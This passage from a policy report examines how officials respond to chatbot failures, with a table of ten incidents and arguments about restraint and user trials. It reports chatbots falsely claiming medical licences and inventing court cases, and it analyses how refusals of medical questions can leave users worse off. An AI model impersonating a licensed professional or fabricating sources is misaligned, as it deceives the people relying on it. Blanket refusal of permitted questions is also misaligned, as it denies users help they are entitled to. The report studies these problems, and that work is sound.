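| A private lawsuit | Possibly, after an injury and with proof of defect or carelessness, and of causation |

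The New York bill and the laws against unlicensed medicine both depend on whether the chatbot gave professional advice, so they could apply equally if it had correctly told the patient to call an ambulance. Private lawsuits are better targeted because the claimant has to show that someone followed the advice and came to harm. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and lawyers mainly take them when the injury is severe, so a tenant who wrongly gives up an $800 deposit has lost too little to justify one.

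## Has reporting on failures led to official action?

Officials have responded to some reported chatbot failures within weeks and to others not at all. They have usually acted fastest when the law already gave them power over someone involved, as a judge has over the lawyers in a case. Often no official has such power when a general-purpose chatbot gives an adult a wrong answer, and a year or more can pass without any known official response.

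### What incident records show

Officials depend heavily on outsiders to learn about chatbot failures, because companies seldom reveal their own. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 failures from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 95% of them, while internal monitoring detected only 24. The archive relies mostly on news reports, which partly explains the gap, since faults that companies find and quietly fix rarely reach the press.

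The researchers also looked for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary US framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems already in use. This is weak evidence of lawbreaking, because they coded the incidents automatically, largely by searching the reports for keywords, and have not yet compared the results with expert judgements. If a company reviewed its chatbot's answers every day but no journalist mentioned it, the software could record a failure to monitor.

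The AI Act also did not cover many of these incidents. The EU adopted it in June 2024, so it was not in force in 2020, and its monitoring duty applies only to systems classed as high-risk, which usually excludes general-purpose chatbots. The 77.1% figure mostly measures how seldom news reports mention monitoring.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations had at least partly complied with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because how an incident came to light was part of the test for monitoring. They also excluded scams, impersonation and pure misinformation, so the study offers little evidence on planted phone numbers or false doctors.

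*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after failures in the same database. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, and its editors had marked 48 of them as having a response. The editors had intended this label for public statements by the companies responsible, not for official action, but they also applied it to reactions from victims and lawmakers. Only five of the 163 reports with the label were voluntary company statements.

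Incidents were more likely to get a response when nobody knew who had built or run the system than when one known organisation had done both. Incidents in the unknown group made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Incidents involving one known organisation made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response.

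Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared deepfakes with self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving operations, federal investigators opened a case, and several states tightened their testing rules. Self-driving incidents returned to their earlier level within a year. Deepfake incidents, adjusted for publicity and the spread of the software, rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of data. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies run self-driving fleets under government permits, whereas anonymous users worldwide run copies of deepfake software. This is their interpretation of two cases, and they did not measure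 how long officials took to respond.

These findings are compatible because Richards and colleagues counted reactions, while Abraham and colleagues asked whether anyone could stop the harm. For example, when fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school came to light in October 2023, police opened an investigation and state lawmakers promised new laws, but nobody could withdraw the software.

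As with self-driving cars, it is clear which company runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. But OpenAI and Google don't need a permit to answer medical questions, so regulators have no permit to suspend.

### Ten failures and the official response

The table below lists ten failures from health, law and security, including three that involve a child's suicide or a false claim to be a doctor. They are not a random sample, and the table includes only failures whose first public report can be dated at least to the month. It omits very recent findings, such as a November study in which six chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics (Simon Fraser University, *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026). It also omits lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice, because no court has tested the allegations. The suicide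 case also rests partly on allegations, but the table includes it because it helps in judging whether officials act quickly when a child dies.

The lag is the time from the first report to the first official response. A plus sign means no response was known by 5 December 2026, though a little-publicised one may exist.

| Failure | First reported | First operator change | First official response | Kind | Lag |
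|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in a New York lawsuit | March 2023 | None known | Judge's order to produce the cases, April 2023 | Inquiry | 1 month |
| New York City chatbot's wrong legal advice | March 2024 | New warning notice, by April 2024 | Comptroller's audit, early 2026 | Inquiry | Almost 2 years |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user | October 2024 | New safety features, October 2024 | Texas attorney general's investigation, December 2024 | Inquiry | 2 months |
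| Wrong login addresses for well-known brands | July 2025 | None known | ThaiCERT's notice, July 2025 | Warning | Days |
| Grok's false tsunami all-clear | July 2025 | None known | None known | – | 16 months+ |
| Scammers' airline numbers in Google's summaries | December 2025 | Unclear | None known | – | 11 months+ |
| Google's misleading liver-test summaries | January 2026 | Two summaries removed, January 2026 | None known | – | 11 months+ |
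| ChatGPT Health's under-triage | February 2026 | Unspecified updates | None known | – | 9 months+ |
| Character.AI "psychiatrist" claiming a licence | May 2026 | None known | Pennsylvania's lawsuit, May 2026 | Enforcement | None |
| Five other chatbots claiming medical licences | June 2026 | None known | None known | – | 5 months+ |

The oldest case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers for an airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge demanded copies the next month. In June 2023 he fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

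Officials responded to four of the ten failures within about two months and to one after almost two years. The other five have no known response, so an average response time would mean little. Pennsylvania's response time is zero only because the state's own investigator found the failure.

Official action that follows a report may have other causes. The Texas investigation covered 15 companies and children's privacy as well as their safety, so it might have happened without the suicide. New York's audit covered the whole MyCity project, not just the chatbot. ThaiCERT's notice, by contrast, was a direct response to Netcraft's findings.

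Operators can move faster than officials when a correction is easy. An OECD incident record, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is dated 2 January. By 11 January, Google had removed the two liver-test summaries, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google still disputed the wider criticism. It said that many of The Guardian's examples came from incomplete screenshots, Search Engine Journal reports.

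### Are children and impersonation treated differently?

Officials seem to act faster on harm to minors, suicide and impersonation than on ordinary wrong answers to adults. The table partly supports this. The child's suicide led to an inquiry within two months, and the FTC and many state attorneys general have since concentrated on minors too. Four of the six failures that involved wrong answers to the general public have no known official response.

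But two quick responses do not fit the pattern. The invented cases in *Mata* misled adult lawyers, and ThaiCERT's warning, issued within days, was about web addresses. Officials do not always act quickly on impersonation either. White reports that a Pennsylvania task force had been looking since February 2026 for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Its work led to the suit against Character Technologies in May, yet five other services were still giving reporters false licence numbers in June. The state may reasonably be waiting to see whether its first case succeeds.

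Officials' existing powers explain more of the differences between cases in the table. Judges control what lawyers file, states license doctors, and attorneys general can use child protection laws. Officials can issue a warning quickly because it requires no power over anyone. When Google's summary misleads an adult about a blood test, no comparable law clearly applies. Ten hand-picked cases can't show whether the type of harm or the available power matters more, because the two often go together.

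Quick official action to protect children can also achieve little. Richards and colleagues note that, after the New Jersey case, the US Justice Department said existing law on child sexual abuse images covered such fakes, but it could not name a single prosecution.

### Why many errors bring no response

One explanation is that no single agency is responsible for the problem. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, states license professionals, courts oversee the filings they receive, and the FTC pursues deceptive business practices. A chatbot can give dangerous advice about a headache without clearly falling under any of their jurisdictions. By contrast, California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report a collision within ten days and disclose the total miles driven each year.

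Harm from a chatbot's answer is also hard to prove. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists, but the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his ChatGPT conversation. A single injured user has little leverage. Richards and colleagues found that Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused the public, but opened an investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organisation. They treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get fuller responses than individuals.

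Adding up press reports does not solve the problem of proof. Abraham and colleagues compared the incident database's press-based record of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires. The database never showed more than four incidents a month, while the official reports showed up to 22. The monthly totals were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

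Officials have little information about chatbot failures except press reports. They also lack a measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars, such as the number of medical questions people ask chatbots each month, so they can't tell whether more reports mean that chatbots are more dangerous or just that more people are using them.

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents could fill part of this gap, but the main US examples cover disasters. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other categories cover incidents such as model theft and loss of control. Developers would not have to report a chatbot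 that told one person with a brain bleed to lie down.

This explanation is weaker in Europe, where the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person. Abraham and colleagues say that providers of general-purpose AI, like providers of high-risk systems, will have to report such incidents. But a company can report only what it knows about, and users who follow bad advice may never tell the company.

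Many governments also want people to use AI. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, and in September 2026 it launched its own chatbot. Within a day, the chatbot gave Gounder some wrong answers to health questions. A government that promotes chatbots has less reason to publicise their mistakes. But this can't fully explain the lack of action, since New York City's chatbot stayed online through 2024 under a different president, and some of the states that restrict AI therapy, such as Tennessee and Utah, have Republican governments.

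Over-reliance may also get less press attention than other AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 news articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The category that includes over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions appeared in 9.3% of them (more than 1,100 articles), the lowest share of the seven categories. But the sample ended before most of the failures in the table, and the model was less accurate on this category than on any other.

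Politicians may also have been slow to join the debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, of which academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. These results are preliminary, come from one country, and cover AI in general.

The lack of a responsible agency and the difficulty of proving harm best explain the pattern in the table. Judges could deal with invented court cases because they already had authority and could check the evidence. With ChatGPT Health's under-triage, no agency is responsible and harm is difficult to prove.

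### The case for restraint

Some officials have deliberately held back. When the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products in January 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary said that investors wanted predictability and that doctors should "choose from a competitive marketplace". Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win for Health-Conscious*, an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, argues that lighter rules make care cheaper and easier to get. It cites Doctronic, an AI platform that renews prescriptions in Utah for $4. It also quotes an estimate that widespread AI adoption could cut US health spending by $200 billion to $360 billion a year, though that figure covers far more than patients asking chatbots for advice.

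The best reason for restraint in regulating chatbots is that many people who use them have no easy access to a doctor or lawyer. A rule that prevents wrong answers may also prevent right ones, and the people who miss out on a right answer are hard to identify. An incident database can record that a chatbot wrongly told someone to stay at home, but it won't record that someone else didn't go to hospital because a chatbot refused to discuss their symptoms.

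A well-meant rule could do harm. Suppose 1,000 people without a doctor ask a chatbot whether their symptoms are urgent. The chatbot is right 80% of the time and everyone follows it, so 800 make the right choice. Without it, they would guess correctly 60% of the time. A new rule raises the chatbot's accuracy to 90% but makes it refuse 40% of the questions. Now 540 of the 600 people who get an answer choose correctly, as do 240 of the 400 who have to guess, so the total falls from 800 to 780. At these accuracy rates, the rule helps only if the chatbot refuses fewer than a third of the questions.

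The result could change if the remaining errors were less deadly, or if a refusal persuaded people to call a nurse. But a legislature that bans medical advice from chatbots assumes without evidence that these effects will be large enough to change it.

AI models also improve faster than officials write rules. The FDA took more than five years to finish its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, and ChatGPT was released during that time. The number of new cases in Charlotin's database of invented citations has fallen during 2026, which he attributes mostly to better models and tools. A detailed rule against the errors of one generation of chatbots may burden the next generation, which makes different errors.

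Alarming test results can also mislead officials. If the FDA had restricted ChatGPT Health in February because the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, it would have based that decision on four vignettes about two conditions. Netcraft's claim that one in three users could reach a site the brand did not own also relied on a misleading count. Regulators would have been right to wait for further review of these results.

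These arguments are strong against bans and compulsory refusals, but much weaker against inquiries and warnings. An agency could ask OpenAI for its data on missed emergencies without blocking any answers. It could also warn travellers that AI summaries may contain scammers' phone numbers. ThaiCERT showed that an agency can issue such a warning within days.

There is also no evidence that officials deliberately held back in every case. The FDA explained its policy on wellness products, but no official in Hawaii seems to have announced a decision not to respond to Grok's false all-clear.

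Makary's trust in doctors' choices also does not fit this market well, because people choose ChatGPT for themselves. He told Fox Business that the FDA did not want people to change their medicines because of a screening tool, but Rock Health's survey suggests that some people already change them after consulting a chatbot.

### The case for testing with real users

Because the Oxford experiment tested people using the models as well as the models alone, it found problems that exam scores had not revealed. This is a reason to require better tests, such as a trial with real users before release, which could give regulators better evidence for deciding whether to act.

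For a health chatbot, such a trial could assign some people to the product and others to whatever they normally use, including search engines with AI summaries. It should measure whether people choose the right level of care, not just whether the chatbot's answer is correct. If participants first wrote down what they would do, researchers could also calculate RAIR and RSR to see whether people were missing good advice or accepting bad advice. The sample should include people who have no doctor, because they could benefit most and are least likely to catch a mistake. A legal version could give tenants an eviction letter and check whether they found the deadline to reply.

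This need not be very expensive for a large company. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford experiment received a basic payment of £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though staff and preparation would have cost far more. Google has run a trial of symptom chatbots with 13,917 people, so recruiting on this scale is possible.

A duty to test would also avoid much of the harm that a ban could do. A company could still release a chatbot that made mistakes, as long as it published how people fared with it. The burden would be reasonable if the duty applied only to products that companies launch specifically for health or legal questions, such as ChatGPT Health. Extending it to every general-purpose chatbot would be harder to justify, because people ask those about almost everything and no single trial could cover every topic.

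Testing can also delay improvements. The Oxford team recruited its participants over about three months, and companies change their chatbots more often than that. If each new version had to wait for a trial, people would keep using an older and perhaps worse one. Regulators could reduce the delay by requiring a full trial for a new product and smaller repeat tests after major changes. They would also need to set the outcomes in advance, since a company could otherwise choose easy cases or report only the results that made its product look good.

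A trial of this size could also miss rare but serious harm. Even if none of 1,298 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 430. (When a trial records no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of people.) At that rate, about 23,000 of ten million users would be seriously harmed. Regulators would therefore need companies to report serious injuries after release, including those that affect only one person.
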